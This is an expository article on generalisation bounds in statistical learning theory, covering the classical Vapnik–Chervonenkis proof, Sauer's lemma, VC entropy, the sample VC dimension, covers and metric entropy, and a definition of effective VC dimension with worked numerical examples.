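# Data-dependent complexity measures and effective VC dimension in generalisation bounds

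## Generalisation bounds and worst-case VC dimension

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a prediction rule's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. In most of these bounds, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a penalty that grows with the richness of the set of rules from which the learner chose. The classical measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is a worst case over all possible data sets, and for many models the resulting penalty is too large to be useful. The alternatives, some of which are called "effective VC dimension", measure richness on the data that actually occur.

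A low training error alone gives no information about the error on new data. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, give the standard example of a rule that returns the correct label on every training point and the wrong label everywhere else. Its training error is 0 and, if no single point has positive probability, its error on new data is 1. A learner free to pick any rule could pick this one, so guarantees depend on which rules the learner could have picked as well as on the one it did.

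### Errors, samples and uniform convergence

Each example is a pair $(x, y)$ drawn from an unknown probability distribution $D$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is a label, $+1$ or $-1$. The training sample $S$ consists of $m$ independent draws from $D$, and new examples come from the same $D$. The bounds in this section do not apply if the distribution changes between training and use, or if the examples depend on each other.

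A hypothesis $h$ is a prediction rule, and the hypothesis class $H$ is the set of rules the learner can choose from. The true error $L(h)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a fresh example from $D$. The training error $\hat L_S(h)$ is the fraction of examples in $S$ that $h$ mislabels. The generalisation gap is $L(h) - \hat L_S(h)$. The learner can compute the training error, so an upper bound on the gap gives it an upper bound on the true error.

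The gap between training error and true error is easy to bound for a single hypothesis chosen before anyone looks at the data. The training error is then an average of $m$ independent zeros and ones, so by Hoeffding's inequality it differs from the true error by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. With 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 0.014 with 95% confidence.

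That argument fails once the data have influenced the choice of hypothesis. Each hypothesis looks better than it is on a small set of samples. These sets differ between hypotheses, so nearly every sample may make at least one hypothesis in a large class look better than it is. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after a single trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye.

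The usual remedy is to require the stronger condition of uniform convergence, which means that the training error is close to the true error for every hypothesis in the class at once. It then does not matter which one the learner selects. For a finite class of $M$ hypotheses, the union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances) gives a failure probability of at most $2M\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. The gap depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, so even a million hypotheses give a gap of only 0.030 with 10,000 examples. But most classes of interest are infinite, and the formula cannot be applied to them directly.

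### Counting labellings

A finite sample can distinguish only finitely many hypotheses. Two hypotheses that label all of $S$ identically have the same training error, so any preference between them must come from something other than the data. We therefore count the different labellings that the class produces on $S$. This number is the shatter count $T(S)$, and it is at most $2^m$. A class shatters a set of points when it produces every possible labelling of that set.

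The growth function $\Pi(m)$ is the largest shatter count over all samples of size $m$. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of points, anywhere in the input space, that the class shatters, or equivalently the largest $m$ for which $\Pi(m) = 2^m$. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, $d$ is infinite.

Thresholds on a line are the simplest case. Each hypothesis has a cut-off $t$ and labels $x$ positive when $x \le t$. The labelling of $m$ distinct points depends only on how many of them satisfy $x \le t$, so there are $m + 1$ labellings. The class shatters any single point but no pair, because no cut-off makes the right-hand point positive and the left-hand point negative, so its VC dimension is 1. Uniform convergence for thresholds amounts to estimating a cumulative distribution function from one sample. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem established in 1933 that this works,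 and *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the classical instance of uniform convergence.

Linear classifiers in the plane separate points with a straight line and label one side positive. They shatter any three points that do not lie on a common line, but they can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. In $p$ dimensions it is $p + 1$. To show that the VC dimension $d$ of a class is at least 3, it is enough to find one shattered set of three points, even if the class fails to shatter other triples, but showing that $d$ is less than 4 requires ruling out every set of four. The VC dimension is not a count of parameters. Bousquet and colleagues mention the rules $\mathrm{sign}(\sin(tx))$, which have the single parameter $t$ and infinite VC dimension.

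### The classical bound in four steps

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, used this counting to prove a theorem about infinite classes. Their proof is still the model for most later work, including the data-dependent bounds.

Step 1 replaces the true error by the error on a ghost sample. The true error involves the whole input space, on which an infinite class can behave in infinitely many ways. So imagine a second sample $S'$ of $m$ further independent draws from $D$. Nobody has to collect it. Suppose that on the real sample some hypothesis $h^*$ has training error more than $\varepsilon$ away from its true error. The choice of $h^*$ depends on $S$ but has nothing to do with $S'$, so as far as $S'$ is concerned $h^*$ is a fixed hypothesis and its error there is probably close to $L(h^*)$. Chebyshev's inequality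 puts the chance of a miss larger than $\varepsilon/2$ at no more than $1/(m\varepsilon^2)$, which is at most one half when $m \ge 2/\varepsilon^2$. Whenever the ghost error does land within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true error, the errors on $S$ and $S'$ differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. Hence

$$P\big(\exists h: |L(h) - \hat L_S(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\,P\big(\exists h: |\hat L_{S'}(h) - \hat L_S(h)| \ge \varepsilon/2\big).$$

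The right-hand side mentions only $2m$ points. (For smaller $m$ the final bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially.)

Step 2 fixes the double sample. The $2m$ draws are independent and identically distributed, so drawing $S$ and then $S'$ is equivalent to drawing $2m$ points together and splitting them at random into two halves. Once the $2m$ points are fixed, the only remaining randomness is in how they are split.

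Step 3 counts the labellings on those points. Hypotheses that agree on all $2m$ points make the same mistakes in both halves, whatever the deal, so the infinite class has shrunk to $T(S \cup S')$ distinct cases. That number is at most $\Pi(2m)$, and Sauer's lemma limits $\Pi(2m)$ in turn. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and any $n \ge d$,

$$\Pi(n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\mathrm{e}n}{d}\right)^{d},$$

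where $\mathrm{e} \approx 2.718$ is the base of natural logarithms and $\varepsilon$ remains the gap. The growth function is thus exponential up to $n = d$ and polynomial from there on; nothing in between is possible.

The lemma has a short proof by induction. If one of the $n$ points is set aside, each labelling of the other $n - 1$ extends to it in either one way or both. The labellings that extend in both ways cannot shatter any $d$ of the remaining points, since adding the missing point would then give a shattered set of size $d + 1$. If $B(n, d)$ is the largest number of labellings of $n$ points that shatters no $d + 1$ of them, it follows that $B(n, d) \le B(n-1, d) + B(n-1, d-1)$. This is the recurrence behind Pascal's triangle, and induction then gives the sum of binomial coefficients. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved their own version with a power of $n$ one higher. With $d = 10$ and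 20,000 points, there are about $10^{6020}$ conceivable labellings, and the lemma allows the class about $2 \times 10^{37}$ of them.

Step 4 applies the union bound. For a single labelling the mistakes sit at fixed places among the $2m$ points. The two halves can differ in error rate by $\varepsilon/2$ only if each half strays from the pooled rate by $\varepsilon/4$, and Hoeffding's inequality for sampling without replacement gives this a probability of at most $2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/8)$. Adding up over all the labellings, and doubling to pay for the ghost sample, gives the result:

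$$P\big(\exists h \in H: |L(h) - \hat L_S(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 4\left(\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d}\right)^{d} \exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

Textbooks differ over the leading constant. Seldin has 2 instead of 4 because his bound limits only how much true error exceeds training error. Bousquet and colleagues state a theorem that corresponds to 2, but their derivation gives 4. The difference has little effect on the bound because the constant is inside a logarithm.

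The bound also requires the event "some hypothesis has a large gap" to have a well-defined probability. It may not have one if the class is uncountable, because the event is then a union over uncountably many hypotheses. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that the probability is well defined. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) proves that the one-sided ghost-sample event has a well-defined probability under mild conditions on how parameters index the class. Linear classifiers satisfy these conditions. Gupta also formalises the main results in the proof-checking language Lean 4. The issue can be ignored for the classes in this section.

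### What the bound gives in numbers

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the failure probability one is prepared to accept, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(d \ln\frac{2\mathrm{e}m}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, which is 95% confidence, the gaps come out as follows.

| VC dimension $d$ | Gap for $m = 10{,}000$ | Gap for $m = 100{,}000$ |
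|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.79 (vacuous) | 0.71 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.79 on the gap is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information. With 10,000 examples, the bound becomes vacuous at $d = 228$, or roughly 44 examples per unit of VC dimension. Even for a linear classifier on nine input features, which has $d = 10$, the bound on the error rate for new cases is still 27% after 10,000 examples without a mistake. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 for this class takes about 90,000 examples.

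Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Alon and colleagues explain that the ghost-sample argument requires a sample of order $(d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and that a later technique, chaining, removes the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ by approximating the class at successively finer scales. The resulting order, $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, is optimal for the worst distribution.

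A larger reduction in sample size is possible when the training error is close to zero. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, consider the case where some rule in the class is exactly right and the learner returns a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample. The larger of $(4/\varepsilon)\log_2(2/\delta)$ and $(8d/\varepsilon)\log_2(13/\varepsilon)$ examples is then enough for a true error of at most $\varepsilon$. With $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 5,600 examples, compared with the 90,000 above.

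Even a cleverer proof mostly could not give a much better bound using the VC dimension alone. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) studies linear classifiers in $p \ge 2$ dimensions whose boundary need not pass through the origin. For every sample size $m$ above $p$, it constructs a distribution on which, with at least some constant probability, a classifier that fits the whole sample has true error of order $p\ln(m/p)/m$. This matches the best general upper bound up to a constant. The paper also finds a narrow exception for lines through the origin in the plane, where, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits the sample has true error at most $\ln(2/\delta)/m$, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.0004.

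No distribution-free guarantee holds for a class with infinite VC dimension. Seldin proves this by taking $2m$ points that the class shatters, making them equally likely, and labelling them at random. A sample of $m$ draws leaves at least half of the points unseen. Some hypothesis fits the sample perfectly and does no better than guessing on the rest, so the expected value of the largest gap between true and empirical error in the class is at least 0.25, however large $m$ is. Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with a sample size that works for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

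The VC dimension is the right measure for a guarantee that holds for all distributions. The numbers in the table are large mostly because such a guarantee has to cover the artificial distributions in these constructions. A user with one particular data set may not need a guarantee that broad.

### Where the worst case enters

After fixing the $2m$ points, Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound the failure probability over the random split into $S$ and $S'$ by $2\,T(S \cup S')\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/8)$, where $T(S \cup S')$ is the number of ways the hypothesis class can label the actual double sample. They then replace this count with $\Pi(2m)$, its maximum over all sets of $2m$ points in the input space. The bound is specific to the data until this replacement, so this is the step to change to obtain a data-dependent bound. Sauer's lemma, applied afterwards, only loosens the count further.

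The actual number of labellings can be far smaller than Sauer's lemma allows. Linear classifiers on 99 features have $d = 100$. If the features are so strongly related that all inputs lie on one straight line in the 99-dimensional space, each classifier acts as a threshold on that line, facing one way or the other. The class then produces at most 40,000 labellings of 20,000 points, while Sauer's lemma allows about $3 \times 10^{273}$. Putting 40,000 into the last step of the proof gives a gap of 0.11 for $m = 10{,}000$, compared with 0.71 in the table for the same class and sample size.

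The proof needs the count for the double sample, half of which is hypothetical, so it does not justify computing $T(S)$ on the training sample and putting that into the formula. The training half might have a small count by luck. In the example, using the training sample's count was safe only because the inputs were known to lie on a line, so every possible double sample had a small count.

### Three kinds of complexity term

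That example separates three kinds of complexity term, which differ in what one must know to evaluate them.

A distribution-free term, such as the growth function or the VC dimension, depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size. It can be calculated before seeing any data, and the resulting bound holds for every data distribution. The bound therefore has the same value for an easy problem as for one with purely random labels. A subtler drawback, described by Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, is that the worst distribution may differ between sample sizes, so the bound follows the upper envelope of many learning curves and need not resemble any of them.

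Distribution-dependent terms measure the class under the true $D$, for example by the average number of labellings it produces on a random sample. They can be far smaller than worst-case terms, as with the inputs on a line. The second half of the 1971 paper uses one to determine exactly when uniform convergence holds for a given distribution. But $D$ is unknown, so evaluating such a term requires outside knowledge of the distribution.

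A data-dependent term is one that the learner can compute from the training sample alone. It is random because it depends on the sample, so a theorem that uses it must show that the bound still holds with high probability when the penalty and the training error come from the same data.

Valle-Pérez and Louis separately classify bounds by whether they depend on the learning algorithm. The classical bound covers every hypothesis in the class, so it uses no information about the algorithm except which hypotheses it might return. An algorithm-dependent bound uses more, such as how little the output changes when one training example changes. For modern neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically much larger than the number of training examples, they argue that data dependence alone is not enough and that a useful bound must take account of the algorithm.

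## Complexity under a fixed distribution: VC entropy and expected VC dimension

The most direct alternative to the worst-case number of labellings is the average number over samples from the true distribution $D$. This average determines whether uniform convergence holds under $D$, and it can be small even for a class of infinite VC dimension. Since $D$ is usually unknown, the average is more useful for explaining when learning works than for certifying a particular model.

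### Two averages of the shatter count

Vapnik and Chervonenkis average the logarithm of the count. For a sample $S$ of $m$ independent draws from $D$, the VC entropy is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(m) = \mathbb{E}\,[\log_2 T(S)].$$

VC entropy is measured in bits and lies between 0 and $m$. For thresholds on a line, it is $\log_2(m+1)$ if points drawn from $D$ never repeat, which gives 13.3 bits for 10,000 examples. A class that shatters almost every sample has the maximum entropy of one bit per example.

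The annealed entropy takes the average first and the logarithm afterwards:

$$\mathrm{Ann}(m) = \log_2 \mathbb{E}\,[T(S)].$$

The 1971 proof leads directly to this version. Averaging its bound for a fixed double sample, $2\,T(S \cup S')\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/8)$, and doubling as before gives

$$P\big(\exists h \in H: |L(h) - \hat L_S(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}\,[T(S \cup S')]\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{8}\right).$$

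With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, every gap in the class is at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8}{m}\left(\ln \mathbb{E}\,[T(S \cup S')] + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The first term in the bracket is the annealed entropy for $2m$ points, in natural logarithms. It is never smaller than the VC entropy and can be larger, because a few samples with very large counts can raise the mean of $T(S)$ while hardly affecting the mean of its logarithm. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (1999) prove in *A sharp concentration inequality with applications* that the annealed entropy is at most 1.44 times the VC entropy.

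### The condition for uniform convergence

Any labelling of a combined sample consists of a labelling of each part, so $T(S \cup S') \le T(S)\,T(S')$. Doubling the sample therefore at most doubles the entropy, so $\mathrm{Ent}(m)/m$ approaches a limit $c$ between 0 and 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also show that for large $m$ nearly every sample has $\log_2 T(S)/m$ close to $c$.

Their theorem is that uniform convergence holds under $D$ if and only if

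$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(m)}{m} = 0.$$

This condition does not depend on the true labels. Whatever they are, each labelling the class can produce gives a different pattern of mistakes, so there are as many patterns as labellings.

To see why the condition is sufficient, choose a gap $\varepsilon$ and consider the double samples on which the class produces at most $2^{m\varepsilon^2/8}$ labellings. For these, the chance that the two halves disagree by $\varepsilon/2$ on some hypothesis is at most

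$$2 \cdot 2^{m\varepsilon^2/8}\,\mathrm{e}^{-m\varepsilon^2/8} = 2\left(\frac{2}{\mathrm{e}}\right)^{m\varepsilon^2/8},$$

which tends to 0 because 2 is less than $\mathrm{e}$. The remaining double samples have more than $\varepsilon^2/16$ bits per point. If $c = 0$, they become vanishingly rare.

To show that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails, so that $c$ is positive. A sample with very many labellings must contain a large shattered subset, because Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings when all shattered subsets are small. With $c = 0.5$, for instance, nearly every large sample contains a shattered subset with about 8% of its points. If a double sample is split at random into $S$ and $S'$, about half of the shattered points land in $S$, and some hypothesis is wrong on all of those and right on all the shattered points in $S'$. Its mistakes on the other points divide about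 evenly between the halves, because it was chosen without regard to how those points were split. The error rates on $S$ and $S'$ then differ by roughly 0.08. Vapnik and Chervonenkis turn this into a proof that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance that some hypothesis in the class has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ tends to 1.

Both directions assume independent draws. *Uniform convergence of Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling* (2010) proves that uniform convergence still holds for classes of finite VC dimension under a broad family of dependent sequences, but it can be arbitrarily slow, so no bound like those above holds for this family.

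The theorem allows for classes of infinite VC dimension, because the large sets that such a class shatters may rarely appear in a sample from $D$. If shattered subsets make up a shrinking share of a typical sample, the entropy per example tends to zero.

### The sample VC dimension

Bertoni, Campadelli and colleagues (1991), in *Polynomial Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies to Probabilities*, measure that share directly. For a sample $S$ of $t$ points, let $C(S)$ be the size of the largest subset of $S$ that the class shatters. This is the sample VC dimension. It is a random quantity, and it never exceeds the ordinary VC dimension. They relate it to the shatter count by

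$$C(S) \;\le\; \log_2 T(S) \;\le\; C(S)\,\log_2 t.$$

The left side holds because a sample with a shattered subset of $k$ points has at least $2^k$ labellings. The right side is Sauer's lemma with the sample as the input space. When $C(S) = 1$, as with thresholds, the right side needs $t+1$ in place of $t$.

Let $M(t)$ be the expected value of $C(S)/t$, the shattered fraction of the sample. Averaging the inequality places the entropy per example between $M(t)$ and about $M(t)\log_2 t$. The sharper form of Sauer's lemma removes the dependence on $t$ and gives

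$$M(t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(t)}{t} \;\le\; M(t)\,\log_2\frac{\mathrm{e}}{M(t)}.$$

For example, if the expected shattered fraction is 1%, the entropy is between 0.01 and 0.081 bits per example. Both bounds tend to zero as the expected shattered fraction does, so the 1971 condition holds if and only if that fraction tends to zero.

Bertoni and colleagues ask a more demanding question, about how the necessary sample size grows with the size of the problem. They take a sequence of problems in which the inputs of the $n$-th problem are strings of $n$ bits, with a distribution and a hypothesis class for each $n$. Every input space is finite, so uniform convergence always holds eventually. Polynomial uniform convergence means that a sample size polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ is enough to keep all gaps below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Writing $M(n,t)$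 for the expected shattered fraction in the $n$-th problem, they prove that this property holds if and only if there is some constant $b > 0$ with

$$M(n,t) = O\!\left(\frac{n}{t^{\,b}}\right).$$

Under this condition, the shattered fraction falls below any level $\eta$ once $t$ is of order $(n/\eta)^{1/b}$, which is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\eta$. If the VC dimension of the $n$-th class is at most $n$, the condition holds with $b = 1$. If it is at most $n^3$, the condition holds with $b = 1/3$, because the fraction is at most both 1 and $n^3/t$, and is therefore at most the cube root of $n^3/t$, which is $n/t^{1/3}$.

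The theorem is about rates. Its constants are poor, and Bertoni and colleagues did not try to find good sample sizes. The proof uses a lemma that requires more than $132\,t_0/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ examples, where $t_0$ is a sample size at which the entropy per example is at most $\varepsilon^2/64$. For thresholds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $t_0$ is about 107,000, so the lemma requires about 28 billion examples. The classical argument with the exact count of $2m+1$ labellings requires about 11,500.

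### Convex sets in a square

Let $D$ be the uniform distribution on a square of area 1, and let each hypothesis label the points of some convex set positive and all others negative. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, and points are in convex position if none lies in the hull of the others. Convex sets shatter exactly the sets of points in convex position. If a point lies in the hull of the others, any convex set that includes the others also includes it. If the points are in convex position, the hull of any subset excludes the remaining points. Any number of points on a circle are in convex position, so the VC dimension is infinite.

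In a uniform sample, however, most points lie well inside the hull of the rest. Ambrus and Bárány (2009), in *Longest Convex Chains*, show that for $m$ uniform points in a convex region of area 1, the largest subset in convex position has expected size about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha A^* m^{1/3}$, where $\alpha$ is a universal constant and $A^*$ is the largest affine perimeter of any convex set inside the region. (For a smooth boundary, the affine perimeter is the integral of the cube root of the curvature.) In the unit square, the maximising set is bounded by four parabolic arcs that touch the square's sides at the sides' midpoints. Each arc adds 1 to the affine perimeter, so $A^* = 4$ and the expected sample VC dimension is about $2\alpha m^{1/3}$.

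The cube root comes from a counting argument. In a triangle, $k$ random points form a convex chain between two of the corners with probability $2^k/(k!\,(k+1)!)$. A sample of $m$ points has at most $m^k/k!$ subsets of size $k$, so the expected number of such chains is at most $(2m)^k/(k!)^3$, or roughly $(2\mathrm{e}^3 m/k^3)^k$. This becomes negligible once $k$ exceeds $3.42\,m^{1/3}$. Ambrus and Bárány obtain the upper bound $\alpha \le 3.425$ this way, sketch a lower bound of 1.577, and conjecture from numerical experiments that $\alpha = 3$. The exact value is still open, according to *Longest convex chains with i.i.d. points* (Bates and Sen, 2026).

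The labellings can also be counted, since each one with at least three positive points corresponds to one convex polygon with corners in the sample. Bárány's *Random Points, Convex Bodies, Lattices* shows how the expected number of such polygons grows. For the unit square, the natural logarithm of this expected number is about $7.56\,m^{1/3}$, which is also the annealed entropy in natural-log units. Putting this entropy into the bound for $2m$ points, with 95% confidence, gives the last column below. All the entries treat the limiting formulas as exact.

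| Sample size $m$ | Expected sample VC dimension, from the proved limits on $\alpha$ | The same if $\alpha = 3$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68 to 148 | 129 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 146 to 318 | 278 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 315 to 685 | 600 | 0.087 |

The distribution-free bound is vacuous in every row. The bound under the uniform distribution shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the usual $m^{-1/2}$, because the complexity term grows with the sample size.

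The cube-root growth rate does not require a uniform distribution. Bates and Sen prove the same rate for convex chains in a triangle under any continuous density, with a constant that depends on the density. If the density is nowhere more than eight times the uniform one, the constant is at most twice its value under the uniform density. The number of dimensions has a larger effect. Bárány reports that in $p$ dimensions the logarithm of the expected number of polytopes grows like $m^{(p-1)/(p+1)}$, so the entropy per example falls like $m^{-2/(p+1)}$. This tends to zero for every $p$, but with ten features, halving it takes about 45 times as much data.

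Suppose the inputs are instead distributed uniformly on a circle inside the square. Any distinct points on a circle are in convex position, so the class of convex sets shatters every sample of distinct points. The sample VC dimension then equals the sample size, and the entropy is one bit per example. If every true label is positive, the polygon with the sample points as its corners makes no training mistakes, but it touches the circle nowhere else, so its true error is 1. Uniform convergence therefore fails under this distribution, although it held for the same class under the previous one.

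### Learning without uniform convergence

A class can be learnable under $D$ even when the entropy condition fails. It is learnable under $D$ if some learner can, for every $\varepsilon, \delta \in (0,1)$, reach true error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ from a number of examples that does not depend on which hypothesis in the class is correct. Uniform convergence implies learnability, because any learner that picks a hypothesis consistent with the sample then succeeds. The converse holds for guarantees that cover all distributions, under mild technical conditions, but can fail for a single distribution.

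Let the inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let the class consist of all finite subsets, each of which labels its own points positive and everything else negative. The class shatters every sample of distinct points, so the entropy is again one bit per example. Uniform convergence fails by the largest possible margin. If the correct labels are all negative, the hypothesis consisting of the sample's own points has training error 1 and true error 0. But every finite set has probability zero, so the rule that labels everything negative has true error 0 whichever finite set is correct, and choosing it requires no data.

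In that version the training error is misleading but harmless, because every hypothesis in the class is equally good. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, adds the whole interval as a hypothesis, which makes the choice of learner matter. If the whole interval is correct, a learner that returns just the sample points fits the data perfectly but has true error 1. A learner that looks at one label and returns the whole interval if it is positive, or the empty set if it is negative, is right with probability 1. Learnability requires only that one learner succeeds, whereas uniform convergence would have guaranteed success for every learner that fits the sample.

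Part of the trouble is that uniform convergence is sensitive to differences between hypotheses even when those differences have probability zero. Each finite set differs from the empty set only on a set of probability zero, and replacing them all with the empty set would leave a single hypothesis, for which uniform convergence is trivial. *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* (2000) notes more generally that the choice of representatives among sets that are equal almost everywhere can determine whether uniform convergence holds.

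Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*, removes this sensitivity when the learner knows only that $D$ is non-atomic. For inputs on the real line, this means that no single point has positive probability. Pestov replaces each point in the definition of shattering with an uncountable set that a hypothesis must include or exclude as a whole. The class of all finite sets and their complements has infinite ordinary VC dimension, but its modified dimension is 1. Under Martin's Axiom, an extra axiom of set theory, a class is learnable under all non-atomic distributions if and only if its modified dimension is finite.

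Bertoni and colleagues left open whether learnability from polynomially many examples implies polynomial uniform convergence. A finite version of the same class shows that it does not. Let the inputs be the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely, and let the class contain every set of at most $2^{n/2}$ strings. For large $n$, a sample of polynomial size almost never repeats a string, so the class almost always shatters it and the expected shattered fraction stays near 1. The learner can nevertheless output the empty set, which is within $2^{-n/2}$ of every hypothesis in the class. If it needs an error $\varepsilon$ smaller than that, then $2^n$ is less than $1/\varepsilon^2$, and a polynomial number of examples is enough for it to see every string and memorise its label.

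### Finite covers and metric entropy

Benedek and Itai, in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions*, study learning when $D$ is known, and measure the size of a class differently, by how many hypotheses are needed to approximate it. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a fresh input from $D$. A cover at scale $\varepsilon$ is a set of hypotheses such that every member of the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest cover. As Kulkarni states their theorem, a class is learnable under a known $D$ if and only if $N(\varepsilon)$ is finite for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Kulkarni points out that $\log_2 N(\varepsilon)$ is the metric entropy of the class, which mathematicians had already studied in other settings.

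The learner that proves sufficiency fixes a smallest cover at scale $\varepsilon/2$ before seeing any data and returns the member with the fewest mistakes on the sample. If some hypothesis in the class is exactly correct, more than

$$\frac{32}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{N(\varepsilon/2)}{\delta}$$

examples are enough for a true error below $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$. In the other direction, no learner succeeds with fewer than $\log_2[(1-\delta)N(2\varepsilon)]$ examples. The reason is that $m$ given inputs can carry at most $2^m$ different sets of labels, so a deterministic learner can return at most $2^m$ different hypotheses on them.

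Covers distinguish the two classes that VC entropy treats alike. The class of finite sets together with the whole interval has a cover of two hypotheses at every scale below 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a finite sample size of about 1,180, although one example is enough. The class of convex sets on the circle has no finite cover at small scales. The open disc together with any set of points on its boundary is convex, so the class can label the circle in every possible way. Kulkarni shows that $N(1/4)$ is infinite for the equivalent class of all Borel sets on $[0,1]$ (essentially every set with a well-defined length). This class contains the set of numbers whose first binary digit is 1, the set whose second digit is 1, and so on, and any two of these sets disagree with probability one half. No learner can therefore succeed on the circle, even with full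 knowledge of the distribution.

If the VC dimension is finite, $N(\varepsilon)$ is bounded by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ that is the same for every distribution. Kulkarni also proves that for any class of VC dimension $d$, some distribution gives $N(\varepsilon) \ge \exp\!\big(2(\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon)^2 d\big)$ for $\varepsilon < 1/4$. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least 65 million hypotheses. Knowing $D$ therefore helps little when $D$ is unfavourable. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (2025) finds that, for the worst distribution, a learner that knows $D$ reduces the sample size by at most a logarithmic factor.

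The advantage of a favourable distribution also depends on knowing it accurately. Suppose the learner knows only that $D$ is a mixture of a known distribution and an arbitrary one, with weight at most $\lambda$ on the arbitrary part. Kulkarni proves that for every $\lambda > 0$, a class is learnable in this setting if and only if its VC dimension is finite. However, a class that is learnable under each of finitely many known distributions is also learnable under all their mixtures.

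The result about arbitrary mixtures concerns errors of every size, including those far below $\lambda$, so its practical effect can be small. If 99% of the inputs are uniform on the square and 1% lie on the circle, convex sets have at least 0.01 bits of entropy per example in the limit, and uniform convergence fails. But the gap on the uniform part still tends to zero, and the circle can add only about 0.01 to the overall gap.

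## Effective VC dimension: definitions and the bound it gives

VC entropy is an average over samples, but a guarantee at 95% confidence requires a level of complexity that a random sample rarely exceeds. The sample VC dimension $C(S)$ provides such a level.

### The definition

Fix a hypothesis class, a distribution $D$, a sample size $n$ and a small probability $q$. The effective VC dimension is the smallest $d$ such that, with probability at least $1-q$, the class shatters no more than $d$ of $n$ points drawn from $D$:

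$$d_q(n) = \min\{\,d : P(C(S) \le d) \ge 1-q\,\}, \qquad S \text{ a sample of } n \text{ draws from } D.$$

With $q = 0.01$, this is the 99th percentile of $C(S)$. Like $C(S)$, it never exceeds the ordinary VC dimension and does not depend on the true labels.

An effective VC dimension of 10 means little without $D$, $n$ and $q$. A larger sample contains every shattered subset of a smaller one, so $d_q(n)$ never falls as $n$ grows. It also never falls as $q$ shrinks. Suppose that $k$ independent draws from $D$ form a shattered set with probability $p > 0$. A sample of $n$ points contains $\lfloor n/k \rfloor$ separate groups of $k$, and the probability that the class shatters none of them is at most $(1-p)^{\lfloor n/k \rfloor}$. Once this falls below $1-q$, the effective VC dimension is at least $k$. Rare shattered configurations therefore affect the effective VC dimension only once $n is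 large enough that a sample is likely to contain them.

### From the definition to a bound

The classical proof counts labellings on the double sample, so the definition has to be applied to $2m$ points. Let $d = d_q(2m)$, and assume $d \ge 1$. Let $A$ be the event that the error rates of some hypothesis on $S$ and $S'$ differ by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. By the ghost-sample step, the chance of a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $2P(A)$. Split $A$ according to whether the double sample is unlucky:

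$$P(A) \;\le\; P\big(C(S \cup S') > d\big) + P\big(A \text{ and } C(S \cup S') \le d\big).$$

The first term is at most $q$ by definition. For the second, $C(S \cup S')$ depends only on which $2m$ points were drawn, not on how they were divided into $S$ and $S'$. Conditioning on a lucky double sample therefore leaves every split equally likely, and the argument about random splits still applies. A condition on $S$ alone would depend on the split and break this symmetry.

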